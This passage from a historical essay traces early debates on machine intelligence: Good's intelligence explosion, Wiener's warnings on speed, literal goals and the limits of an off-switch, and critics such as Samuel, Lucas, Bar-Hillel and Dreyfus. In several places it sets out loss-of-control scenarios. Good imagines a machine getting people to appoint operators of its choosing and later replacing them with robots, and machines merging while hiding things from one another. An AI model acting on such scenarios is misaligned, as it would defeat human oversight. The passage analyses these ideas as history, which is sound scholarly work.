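| Always one year | 50 years |
| 10% longer than the one before | about 1,164 years |
| Less, in proportion to the designer's ability | about 11 years |

If each generation takes 10% longer than the last, ability rises in a straight line, by a tenth of its starting level every year, which few people would call an explosion. If abler designers instead work proportionally faster, any number of further generations would fit into the first 11 years. That is a sign that something outside the calculation, such as the speed of experiments or the supply of computer chips, would eventually limit the rate of improvement.

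Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", returns shrink quickly because most problems need exponentially more computing for each further step. If a machine that puts *w* units of work into improving itself gains only log(*w*) units, a million units of work yield about 13.8. When the machine adds that gain to the original million and repeats the process, the return rises by less than 0.00002, so the machine has in effect stopped improving. In an "intelligence combustion", machines speed up economic growth gradually, because each contributes little next to the rest of the world. In an "intelligence explosion", one system rewrites its own software or obtains more computers, and so improves itself faster than anyone can build a chip factory.

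He defended the third outcome partly with evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so evolution does not seem to have needed exponentially more effort for each gain in intelligence. In a note, he called this "incredibly oversimplified". The argument also has the same weakness as Good's step from lizard to baby, since engineers may find different things hard.

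Yudkowsky's other argument is more convincing. People have long used the gains from agriculture, science and computing to make further gains, but have never been able to use them to make their brains larger or faster. The steady growth of human economies therefore does not show whether machines, which could do this, would grow at a similar rate or a faster one. A machine could change its own software in minutes, but might then have to wait weeks for experimental results to find out whether the change was an improvement.

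## Wiener on speed, literal purposes and loss of control

Good's intelligence explosion depends on a machine that can outdo people at designing machines. Norbert Wiener thought people could lose control of much simpler machines, including machines less intelligent than their owners. He came to this view gradually. In the 1940s he worried mainly about who would own the machines. By 1960 he also worried about what a machine might do while following its owner's instructions literally.

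### Dubarle's governing machine

Wiener wrote in *Cybernetics* in 1947 that some people hoped the new science would improve the understanding of human beings and society enough to outweigh its contribution to "the concentration of power". He called this "a very slight hope". Steve Heims quotes the passage in his introduction to *The Human Use of Human Beings* (Wiener, 1950), a book for general readers that Wiener revised in 1954.

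According to Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010), *Cybernetics* came out in Paris and the United States on 22 October 1948. On 28 December *Le Monde* printed a review by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar with a keen interest in logic. In it, Dubarle looked ahead to a "machine à gouverner", or governing machine. Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reproduces the review.

Dubarle grouped computers with anti-aircraft predictors, chess-playing machines and machines that might one day run a postal cheque service, because all of them gather information and turn it into knowledge or decisions. He then asked whether a machine could do the same for a government. It would collect figures on production and markets, allow for the average psychology of the population and work out the most probable course of events. It would not need certainty, just as an anti-aircraft predictor only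 estimates the most likely position of a pilot who knows that gunners are shooting at him. The governing machine would then choose the best policy, much as a chess machine chooses a move. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every field and could, without violence, leave everyone else to choose between quick ruin and cooperation with its plan.

Dubarle also saw that the machine might fail, because human affairs resemble a game with incomplete rules that change as the players react to the results. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just got the American presidential election wrong. He thought forecasts could stay reliable only if most people were ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit them, or if they willingly left the decisions to a privileged few. He warned that the result might be a stable world state and "a world worse than hell for every clear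 mind".

Wiener translated a long extract from the review and replied that Dubarle's machine was far too crude to take control by itself. He feared that a group of people would use such machines to control everyone else, or that political leaders would adopt methods as narrow as a machine's. He thought the second danger had already arrived, because both sides in the Cold War were planning policy with game theory, the mathematical study of conflict that von Neumann had founded. He also counted government offices, armies and corporations as machines "of flesh and blood" when their members acted only as parts.

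In this reply, the machine's owners are safe but endanger everyone else. In his 1960 article in *Science*, Wiener argued that the owners are in danger too.

### Acting faster than people can understand

In that article, Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to understand everything a machine does. But they might take longer to understand it than the machine takes to do it, so their criticism could come too late to prevent harm. He compared the operator to a driver who sees a wall but hits it before he can stop the car.

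The Manchester computer of 1951, which did a day's worth of desk-calculator multiplications in two seconds, gives an idea of the difference in speed. To check one hour of its multiplications, a person with a desk calculator would need

3,600 / 2 = 1,800 working days,

or about seven years. A second computer could check the arithmetic as fast as the first one did it, but somebody would have to tell it in advance what counted as a mistake.

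Machines that learn are even harder to follow. Wiener described several levels of game-playing machine. A machine at the lowest level weighs the features of a position by fixed rules, which the programmer can read. A machine at the next level studies the record of past games and changes the weights. One above that might also decide how much of the record is still relevant, since old games lose their value as styles of play change. A programmer who wants to know why a machine made a move may therefore have to study its whole history. Wiener concluded that such programming leaves the designer and operator without an "effective understanding" of many of the steps the machine takes to reach its conclusions.

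Wiener's argument applies even to a machine less clever than its operator. The machine only has to be faster and more precise than people over a limited range of tasks, and such machines already existed. Wiener thought the brain was far superior at the higher levels and expected it to stay ahead at some level for a long time.

Speed is dangerous only when a machine acts on its results directly and nobody can undo the action. The users of the Manchester computer, by contrast, could read its results at leisure and throw them away if they looked wrong. Wiener warned about action that is "so fast and irrevocable" that people lack the data to intervene in time.

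### Information as well as a switch

People who were not worried about machines usually assumed that somebody could switch them off. Wiener replied that a machine's owner may have a switch that works perfectly but no way of knowing when to use it. He compared the owner to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have healthy muscles and motor nerves but cannot stand up because he receives no signals about where his legs are.

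Wiener's industrial example was a bottle factory with a program for maximum productivity. The owner might go bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles that he could not sell, before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The size of the stock depends on two delays:

unsold bottles = daily surplus × (days to notice + days to stop).

If the factory makes 100,000 bottles a day and sells 60,000, it has 7.2 million unsold bottles after 180 days. A better switch shortens only the time needed to stop the factory, which may already be a few minutes. If somebody had counted the stock every evening, the owner would have noticed the surplus at 40,000 bottles.

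Speed plays little part in this example, because six months gives a person plenty of time to count bottles. A human manager whose pay depended on output might ruin the owner in the same way, and the remedy is easy. The factory is therefore a poor example of a machine that people cannot control, but it shows that a machine can do its owner great harm without any intelligence.

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), which drew on lectures from 1962, Wiener explained why people seldom make such mistakes when they act for themselves. They compare their progress with what they expected at each stage, and turn back if something looks wrong. If designers put the whole process inside a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished, they have to foresee every step. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of a car that steered itself by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle that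 let him take over if it headed for a tree.

That handle works because a passenger can recognise a tree as a danger. Wiener had much less faith in the "failsafe" devices that people were proposing to prevent accidental nuclear war. An engineer can design a pump to empty itself instead of exploding when it breaks, because he knows that pumps can explode, but he cannot do the same for a danger that nobody has thought of. Wiener accepted that failsafe devices might be necessary, but said that they were never sufficient.

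In these cases, nothing resists the owner once he decides to act. But Good argued in 1970, in a passage that lukeprog quotes, that being ready to cut off an ultraintelligent machine's power would not be enough. The machine could get people to appoint operators of its choice and later replace those operators with robots, he argued, so people would have to watch its "motivation".

### The purpose given and the purpose meant

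The last step of Wiener's argument is that a machine may do only what its owner asked for, which may not be what he wants. If it did what he wanted, it would be harmless even if he could neither follow it nor stop it in time.

Wiener's most serious case was nuclear war. He thought learning machines might well help to decide when to launch the missiles. They could not learn this from experience, because fighting enough nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would have changed in the meantime. They would have to learn from war games, and someone would have to define winning. If that definition did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" but the nation would not survive.

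A small example shows how easily this could happen. Suppose that a war game gives one point for each enemy base destroyed and takes nothing away for the loss of one's own cities. One plan destroys six bases and loses no cities. Another destroys ten bases and loses all twenty of the country's cities. The machine prefers the second plan by ten points to six. The designers notice this and subtract a tenth of a point for each lost city. The second plan now scores

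10 − (20 × 0.1) = 8,

and the machine still prefers it. It will choose the first plan only if each city costs more than a fifth of a point. The designers therefore have to think of everything that matters and also give each thing the right weight.

In 1964 Wiener added a reason to expect the rules of the war game to understate the damage from nuclear war. Nobody was an expert on nuclear war, because nobody had fought one in which both sides used the weapons. Estimates of the damage were therefore guesses, and people who guessed low could present themselves as patriots. Generals also stood to lose their purpose, and missile companies their market, if such a war made no sense. He expected many of the people who programmed the war game to forget its consequences.

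He illustrated the general point with W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw". An old couple acquire a dried paw that grants three wishes, and they wish for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that the son has died in an accident and that the company is offering them £200 in sympathy. They wish him back, hear a knocking in the night and use the last wish to send the ghost away. Wiener wrote that this sort of magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for", and he expected the same of automation. In 1960 he had advised people using a machine they cannot interrupt to make sure they have given it the purpose they really want and not just "a colorful imitation of it".

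The trouble may start before anyone programs a machine, because people may not know what they want. In 1954 Wiener complained that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", by which he meant the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He told of a prominent engineer who bought an expensive player piano but was interested only in the mechanism, not the music.

### The intelligent slave

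Wiener thought that making a machine intelligent enough to work out what its owner really meant would create a new problem, which he compared to a contradiction in slavery. A slave owner wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to help him and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". Wiener supposed that many clever Greek slaves had in practice ruled their less intelligent Roman masters. He concluded that as machines worked at a higher level, the machine dominance Butler had foreseen would come nearer.

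The history of Greek slaves is a doubtful guide to machines, because a slave had wishes of his own, which often conflicted with his master's. But the argument can be made without those wishes. Suppose that a master orders his slave to sell the wheat at market today, and the price collapses in the morning. A completely obedient slave sells at a loss, while an intelligent slave who wants only to serve his master disobeys and brings the wheat home. To profit from the slave's intelligence, the master has to let him depart from his instructions and rely on him to understand their purpose. If the slave misunderstands it, perhaps because he doesn't realize that the master needs the money that evening at any price, his intelligence makes matters worse. An owner can therefore have a machine that is both fairly intelligent and fairly obedient, but each increase in the machine's discretion takes away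 some of his control.

Some people might give up that control gladly. In *God and Golem*, Wiener described "gadget worshipers", who admire machines because they carry out dubious orders without objecting or showing doubt. He suspected they also liked having something to blame. Armies issue a few blank cartridges to a firing squad so that no soldier can be sure he killed anyone, and Wiener expected the official who started the next nuclear war to ease his conscience in a similar way.

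### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program had supplied some of Wiener's evidence, replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. He reused Wiener's title and added the words "A Refutation" (footnote in *Governing AI Agents*, 2025). Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will (quoted in *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, Today in Science History). Apart from rare malfunctions, he argued, it puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's, "as specified in advance", or subsidiary ones that it derives from these by the programmer's rules. He thought that anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

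Samuel was defending the opinion that Wiener had attributed to the man in the street, but most of what he wrote is compatible with Wiener's argument. The bottle factory has no will. Its owner specified maximum productivity in advance, and the machine derived from this the subsidiary intention of making bottles all summer. It followed the rules at every step, but the owner still went bankrupt. Samuel treated the intention a programmer specifies as the same as the intention he has, and Wiener's warning is about the difference between them. Samuel's own work contains an example, since he had observed that reversing one sign would have made his program learn to lose.

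Samuel's reply is more effective against Wiener's wording than against his argument. Wiener wrote of machines that show "originality", escape from their makers and might come to dominate people, and he compared them to slaves and to a vengeful genie. This language suggests machines with plans of their own, which his argument about speed and literal purposes does not support.

In 1964 Wiener answered the point about what people put into a machine, without mentioning Samuel's article. He agreed that, in one sense, the designer had built all of the checkers program's unexpected intelligence into it. But he argued that the designer could not have foreseen all of its new habits, or the designer would have beaten it easily. According to Wiener, the program beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable time, until Samuel improved with some instruction and practice.

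The philosopher Hans Jonas had raised a related objection in "A Critique of Cybernetics" (1953). Ten years earlier, Wiener and two colleagues had defined purposeful behaviour as behaviour that feedback directs towards a goal. By this definition, a torpedo that steers by the sound of a ship has a purpose. Jonas replied that they had confused serving a purpose with having one. He argued that the torpedo serves the purpose of the people who fired it, whereas an animal has purposes of its own because it has needs. An animal must keep acting to stay alive, but a machine still exists when it stops.

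Jonas's distinction weakens the claim that a feedback machine is like an animal, but it does not undermine Wiener's 1960 warning. A torpedo that turned round and homed in on the ship that fired it would endanger the crew even though it had no purpose of its own. Wiener was worried because the safety of a machine that only serves purposes depends on which purpose people have given it.

Samuel never changed his mind. In comments drafted for a colleague in March 1981, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later concern with automation as "an almost paranoid obsession" and judged his fears "largely unjustified". Computers had done a great deal of good by then, but Wiener's worst case was a machine with the authority to start a nuclear war. The fact that no such war had happened is weak evidence that such a machine would be safe.

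The same comments suggest that the two men were closer than either thought. Samuel praised a 1952 paper in which Wiener had written that machines did not threaten people through any will of their own, and that their dangers were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel thought this conclusion was still valid. A bad rule for winning a war game is such a shortcoming, and Wiener later added that a fast machine may leave people no time to notice it.

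### Goals that nobody can write down

Wiener did propose a remedy for tasks such as translation, where success depends on human judgement that nobody can reduce to rules. One test is to have one machine translate an English text into Danish and another translate it back, and compare the two English versions. Wiener called this test necessary but not sufficient. Two machines that left every word in English would pass it perfectly. He therefore wanted an expert translator to correct the machine's exercises, as a schoolteacher corrects a pupil's. In time the machine might learn enough to need only an occasional refresher course. He wanted doctors to keep a similar role in diagnosis, and predicted that a machine that worked without them would sooner or later cause many deaths.

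A human critic can catch mistakes that no written rule covers, but the machine has to run slowly enough for the critic to keep up, losing some of the speed that made it attractive. The critic must also be able to tell good work from bad, and Wiener pointed out that nuclear war has no experts who can do this.

AI developers now use a similar method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a system's answers, a second system learns to predict their preferences, and the developers train the first system to score well on those predictions. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the old problem returns because the learned preferences are only a stand-in for what people want. It concludes that the objective a system receives will inevitably differ somewhat from the goal its developer intends. This supports Wiener's claim that a machine may pursue an imitation of its owner's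 purpose, but it also undermines his advice to be "quite sure" of having put in the right purpose. If the difference is inevitable, nobody can be sure of that, and people have to rely more on his other precaution, keeping the ability to inspect a machine's work and change its course.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) agrees with Wiener that a system can carry out its task effectively and still cause what its designers wanted to avoid. But it argues that whether an incomplete instruction is dangerous depends on the task, the surroundings and the actions open to the system. A badly instructed bottle factory can only make too many bottles. The monkey's paw is a misleading comparison in this respect, because it could do anything, including kill a man to raise £200.

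Researchers have since divided Wiener's problem into types. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) lists three ways in which designers can misspecify a reward. They may give the right considerations the wrong weights, as in the war game that deducts a tenth of a point for a city. They may measure a different property from the one they care about, as the factory owner does when he counts bottles instead of profit. Or they may measure the right property over too narrow a range of cases. The paper distinguishes these from "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system keeps its abilities after training but pursues something other than the reward it was trained on. Designers can therefore specify the reward correctly and still get a machine with the wrong goal.

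Wiener never described that case clearly, but he came close in 1954, when he wrote that only machines that cannot learn are like the monkey's paw. A machine that learns, he said, is more like the genie in the bottle, because nothing obliges it to make the decisions its owners would have made or would accept. He also warned that a learning chess machine might change "without notice" into a machine for some other task if its designers had not fixed the rules of chess in place, and that badly chosen opponents could ruin a good machine, as bad riders ruin a horse. In these examples the fault lies in what the machine has learned. Ten years later he no longer distinguished between the two kinds of machine, and he expected learning machines to be as literal-minded as the paw.

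## Arguments that machines would stop short of human intelligence

Wiener's warnings apply even to machines of very modest intelligence, but Turing's and Good's forecasts fail if no machine can reach the human level. By the early 1960s a program had beaten its author at checkers, which made Lovelace's objection hard to defend in its simple form. Critics instead based their arguments for a limit on a theorem of logic, the everyday knowledge people use to understand a sentence, and the difficulty of organising a very large brain.

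### Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument

In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent set of axioms and rules, meaning one that never proves both a statement and its denial, can prove every truth of arithmetic. For any such system that covers adding and multiplying whole numbers, he showed how to construct a formula that amounts to "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system could prove this formula, it could also prove that a proof exists, which contradicts the formula. A consistent system therefore cannot prove the formula, and since this is what the formula states, the formula is true.

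In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, the Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961) used Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that minds are not machines. He pointed out that a machine has a finite number of parts, and so a definite number of starting assumptions and types of operation. With enough time and paper, a person could write these down as axioms and rules of proof. Anything the machine could produce as a truth of arithmetic would then be a theorem of the written system. A random element would make no difference if it chose only between valid steps. Lucas concluded that if the machine is consistent, there is a formula it cannot produce as true, although a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the formula is true.

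An engineer could add the missing formula as a new axiom, but the enlarged machine would have a new Gödel formula. Lucas also considered a machine that kept adding these formulas automatically for ever. It would still need a finite rule for generating them, and a person could apply Gödel's method to the system that included the rule.

### Turing's replies

Turing had answered an argument of this kind in 1950. He preferred to discuss his own theorem, because it dealt directly with machines. For any machine that answers yes-or-no questions, someone can describe a related machine and ask, "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" The first machine will either answer wrongly or never answer. Turing objected that people had merely asserted, without proof, that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers themselves, and that catching out one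 machine is a "petty triumph" when another might answer the same question correctly.

Lucas replied that he was asking only whether minds and machines were the same, not which was superior. He described a game in which an opponent offers a definite machine as a model of the mind and Lucas looks for something it cannot do. The opponent may then offer a better machine, but Lucas can find a fault in that one too. This answers Turing's point about other machines, but it makes the conclusion matter much less for the forecasts. Lucas accepted that a machine might do better than a human mind "in nearly all respects". It might, for example, design better machines and start Good's intelligence explosion without ever producing its own Gödel formula.

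Turing's other reply was that an intelligent machine would make mistakes. In his 1947 lecture he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*. Gödel's theorem limits only consistent systems, so a machine that sometimes guesses may assert its own Gödel formula, though it will also assert some falsehoods. In 1950 Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", such as an electrical fault, from "errors of conclusion", in which a machine works as designed but types out something false.

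Lucas discussed one such machine, which the logician Hartley Rogers had suggested. It would provisionally adopt unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas answered that the machine must choose these statements either by a rule, in which case Gödel's method applies to the rule, or at random, in which case nobody would take it for a mind. But at any moment the statements it had adopted might contain a contradiction that nobody had found yet, so a person could not be sure that its Gödel formula was true.

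### Whether people know that they are consistent

This uncertainty affects Lucas's whole argument. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if a system is consistent, its Gödel formula is true, and a machine that can do ordinary arithmetic can usually prove that much about itself. A person can go further than the machine only by adding that it is in fact consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If Lucas's mind were the machine, he would therefore have to know that he was consistent without proving it within his own system.

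The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. An inconsistent system can prove every formula, including its Gödel formula, so Lucas's argument could not show that such a machine was inferior to a person. Lucas replied that people's inconsistencies are "mistakes rather than set policies". He said that people withdraw one of their statements when they notice they have contradicted themselves, and that they are not willing to assert just anything. He thought people could give good informal reasons for believing themselves consistent, and that they had to assume it to think at all.

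But people may have to assume something false. Lucas himself mentioned that naive set theory, though deeply embedded in common-sense thinking, had turned out to be inconsistent. Checking a machine as complicated as a brain would be far harder than checking a short list of axioms.

A reply in the same journal, also called *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), objected to settling the question by "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". Critics have also applied this kind of argument to Lucas himself, with sentences such as "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that the sentence is true and say so, while Lucas would contradict himself if he did, but nobody concludes from this that their minds are superior to his.

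Lucas also conceded that a very complicated machine might "begin to have a mind of its own". He would no longer call it a machine, because nobody could predict its behaviour, or even the limits of its behaviour, from its parts. This concession excludes ordinary digital computers, however elaborate their programs. But the forecasters cared about what engineers could build, whether or not Lucas would call it a machine.

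The argument still has defenders. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* notes that if the argument is correct, nobody can build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human being. The same article says that it has drawn numerous objections, and most logicians reject it. In practice, it has not stopped AI systems from proving theorems that had defeated mathematicians.

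### The box in the pen

A more practical objection came from people who had tried to make computers translate. One of them, the Israeli philosopher Bar-Hillel (1960), claimed in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* that no "existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to work out what "pen" means in the following story. A boy called John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen". A reader knows at once that "pen" means a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen.

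Bar-Hillel was arguing against a 1949 memorandum by the American mathematician Warren Weaver that had helped start research on machine translation. Weaver thought that a reader could settle the meaning of any word by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel agreed that this was true of an intelligent reader, who already knows how big boxes and pens are, but he denied that it was true of a computer with a dictionary. Lists of related words would not solve the problem either. A program that took "inkstand" as a sign of a writing pen would correctly translate "The pen was in the inkstand" but mistranslate "The inkstand was in the pen".

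When Bar-Hillel put this example to colleagues, they first asked why a machine could not have the necessary knowledge. He replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", an idea he called "utterly chimerical", because people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, and so on.

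This example is weaker than it looks, because a program that stores the number eight and can compare two numbers will produce any of those facts on request. Bar-Hillel admitted that a machine might make such inferences, but said that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it do so as people do. In the late 1950s, however, McCarthy's *Programs with Common Sense* had outlined a program that would hold everyday facts as sentences of formal logic and draw immediate conclusions from them. McCarthy agreed with Bar-Hillel that programs could not yet do some verbal reasoning that almost any person finds easy.

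Bar-Hillel also warned that early progress in translation was misleading. Suppose that a program starts with tens of thousands of possible renderings of a 20-word Russian sentence and settles all but four words, each of which still has three possible meanings. That leaves

3⁴ = 81

renderings, and the work looks almost finished. Bar-Hillel called this the "80% fallacy". He expected the last fifth of the work to take many times as much effort as the rest, with a few percent always out of reach. He wanted researchers to accept that a human editor would have to correct the output, and to build practical aids for translators. At this point he was ruling out high-quality automatic translation only for "the foreseeable future". Two years later Bar-Hillel (1962) went further and wrote that the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach" that of qualified human translators.

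Bar-Hillel was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, but wrong that no imaginable program could have it. Current language models easily interpret the sentence about the box and the pen. They acquired the knowledge by training on an enormous amount of text, much of which mentions the sizes and uses of ordinary things, rather than from a universal encyclopedia written for them. Weaver's faith in context has therefore held up better than Bar-Hillel expected, although the context that mattered included millions of other documents as well as the words around "pen".

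### Taube and Dreyfus

Other critics extended the attack from translation to artificial intelligence as a whole. In *Computers and Common Sense*, the librarian Mortimer Taube (1961) examined the evidence that machines could ever translate, make decisions, learn "in the same sense as humans learn" or carry out every other intelligent operation. He called thinking machines a myth in the book's subtitle, *The Myth of Thinking Machines*. Historians still find the book useful, and Bardi (2024), in *Mortimer Taube’s Critique of AI*, treats it as a contribution to the history and philosophy of science. But the forecasts that machines would surpass people do not require machines to learn in the same sense as humans. Samuel's checkers program beat him even though it probably did not learn in the same sense as he did.

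The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus wrote "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He argued that the field had repeatedly had quick success on simple problems and then made little progress, and he compared its researchers to alchemists who took their first results as a sign that they would soon make gold. He explained this pattern by contrasting how people and computers solve problems. A good chess player notices that one part of the board looks promising and counts out moves only there, without having searched the rest. People also tolerate ambiguity and pick out what is essential in a situation. Dreyfus thought that people did all this without following explicit rules, and that a digital computer could only follow such rules.

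In his later book, *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus discussed an older version of this idea. The seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes had argued that a machine needs a particular arrangement of its parts for each action, so it could never have enough arrangements to deal with everything that happens in life. Dreyfus found the argument interesting and thought that some version of it might be valid. Computers, however, had greatly weakened Descartes's premise. In 1950 Turing put the number of possible states of the Manchester machine at about

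2¹⁶⁵'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

Turing wrote that people who said a machine could not behave in many different ways were saying that it could not have much storage. More storage gives a machine more possible states, but that is not enough, because the machine must also go into the right one.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a hostile reply called *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He said he did not care whether Dreyfus thought machines would play chess or ping-pong. He called Dreyfus's conclusions "banal" because any taxi driver believed them just as firmly, and complained that people praised his papers for those conclusions without checking the arguments.

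Dreyfus's argument was still a good criticism of programs in which people tried to write down every rule, but it is much less effective against systems that learn from examples. Computers running these systems still follow explicit rules, but the rules are for adjusting and combining millions of numbers, and nobody has to state what makes a chess position promising. Turing's child machine and Good's network were both attempts to avoid writing such things down, so even in 1965 Dreyfus's argument applied better to existing programs than to the machines they had predicted.

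### Whether a larger brain would work

In 1962 Good himself worried that very large brains might be unmanageable, which would also explain why genius is supposedly close to madness. But he preferred a simpler explanation, that both geniuses and madmen are often mistreated in their youth.

He also passed on a warning from R. A. Fairthorne, a British specialist in information retrieval, that experiments with artificial neural networks might be very misleading if the networks were too small. Fairthorne compared this to the "scale effect" in mechanical engineering. Doubling every dimension of a beam makes it eight times as heavy but only quadruples its cross-section, so each square centimetre has to carry twice the load. A model bridge may therefore stand when a full-sized copy would collapse. In a network, the number of possible connections grows faster than the number of units. Ten units can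 form 45 pairs, while 1,000 units can form 499,500.

Fairthorne's warning applies to disappointing results as well as successful ones, since neither kind in a small network shows how a large one would perform. Nobody in 1962 could afford to test a large one, so Good's "odds on" judgment against a ceiling was a guess.

Good described what would follow if machines stopped short of human intelligence. They would still be "fantastically useful" for finding information. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, although most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. Any explosive progress in science would have to come from specially bred men and women, who Good thought might then find a way to overcome the machines' limits.

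Developers have since trained networks with hundreds of billions of adjustable connections, and larger networks have usually done better than smaller ones of the same design. This is good evidence against the fear that big networks are unmanageable, though it does not rule out a limit at some greater size.

### The dispute in *Fortune*

In October 1964 the American business magazine *Fortune* brought the question to a much wider public with *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964). The article described three fears: that computers would cause mass unemployment, that they would become intelligent enough to push people into a humiliating and inferior role, and that people would let computers make moral and social decisions. Burck reported that the researchers disagreed "widely and acrimoniously" about what they had already done and what they would do next.

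Burck relied mainly on Samuel to argue that machine intelligence had a ceiling. Samuel expected programs that would tell one machine how to design and build a more powerful one, which is most of what Good's intelligence explosion requires. But he insisted that no machine could do this until people had shown it how. He also thought that teaching a machine to be intelligent took a higher order of understanding than the intelligence it would imitate, so people would "necessarily be on top". Burck reasoned similarly that to make a computer write like Shakespeare, a programmer would have to decide exactly what makes Shakespeare good and then write it all down in a program several times as long as Shakespeare's works.

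Evolution is a counterexample to Samuel's principle, because it produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Modern AI is another, because its developers know how to train a model but understand only a little of how the trained model works.

Samuel allowed that someone might build an artificial brain that acted independently of people. He put the chance at about the same as that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate that the parts would cost over a quintillion dollars (10¹⁸), even at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. His own figures do not support this. He gave the brain 10 billion cells with an average of 100 connections each, which comes to

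(10¹⁰ × $0.05) + (10¹² × $0.01) = $10.5 billion.

The printed figure is almost 100 million times too high, so it gave readers of *Fortune* far too strong an impression that cost alone made an artificial brain impossible.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon countered that people are no less determined than computers, since genes program them at birth and experience programs them afterward. They thought that a large program, written by many people over a long period and able to change itself with experience, might one day surprise even its programmers. People would then have to call it creative or change their definition of the word.

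The psychologist Ulric Neisser argued that human thought grows with the person, is bound up with emotion and serves many motives at once, and that no existing or proposed program had any of these characteristics. He thought a computer without them would be safe enough in technical work, where success is easy to define, but worried that people might also use it to make military, economic or moral decisions. On this view, the limits of machine intelligence would make machines more dangerous, because they would lack the judgement that such decisions require.

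### Easy questions that models still get wrong

The critics of the 1960s expected machines to fail at things that people find easy, and to some extent machines still do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 elementary questions. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

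The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers had grouped the questions into sets of four close variants, and they also measured how often a model was consistently right across repeated tries and variants. By this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%. Consistency is a much harder test because a model that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

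These results do not suggest a fixed ceiling. The best five models got at least one right answer in every group when given four tries, so they could do the tasks, but not reliably. The test also exaggerates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four tries.

Most of the mistakes differed from the kind Bar-Hillel predicted. Only four of the 136 groups test common sense about the physical world, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, where more reasoning time helped models much less than it did with text. An editor's note to Good's 1962 essay came closer, suggesting that human scientists might keep an advantage in some fields because they could get clues from experiences "not translatable into machine language".

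Bar-Hillel's practical advice has held up better than his prediction. He argued that even if a program got only one sentence wrong in several pages, somebody would still have to check all of its work, because the program would not mark its mistakes. The same is true of a model that gets each step of a job right 97% of the time. If its mistakes are unrelated, it has only about a 5% chance of finishing 100 steps without one.

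## Machines as successors to humanity

The critics did not show that machines must stop short of human intelligence, so the forecasters still had to consider what would become of people if machines overtook them. They often treated three separate questions as one: how machines might come to rule, whether people would survive, and whether anyone should regret the change. Answering one does not settle the others. Butler's machines rule over healthy, well-fed people, and he still thought this intolerable. Someone who expects machines to lead better lives than people do might accept even human extinction.

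### Advice that turns into government

In his 1962 essay, Good imagined machines coming to power peacefully, by giving good advice. He thought very intelligent machines with the right "motivation" could make useful political and economic suggestions. People would need these suggestions because the machines would create problems by existing. They would eliminate disease, which would lead to overpopulation, and the robots they designed would put people out of work. These robots would take orders from people, but their "brains" would probably be inside the main machines, so anyone who wanted to use the robots against a main machine would have to send the order through that machine.

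Good expected the machines to communicate much faster than committee members can by talking. If the links were tight enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several. He wanted there eventually to be only one of these "oracles", controlled by the United Nations, because separate machines might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, the machines could hold a summit conference, possibly by satellite, and would "presumably decide to connect themselves together". Good called this a possible route to world government and joked "Oracles of the world unite!", a play on the *Communist Manifesto*.

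He did not explain why the machines would agree to this. Suppose that each machine serves its own country and has an even chance of winning a conflict. Count victory as 100, defeat as 0 and the cost of fighting as 20 for each side. Fighting is then worth

(1/2 × 100) − 20 = 30

to each country, while a merger with equal shares is worth 50. Both machines should prefer the merger, but only if each can check that the other is honest about its aims. If the American machine could use the merger to take everything, the Russian one would do better to fight. Human diplomats have the same problem. Machines that could inspect each other's programs might find it easier to solve, though each would also be good at hiding things.

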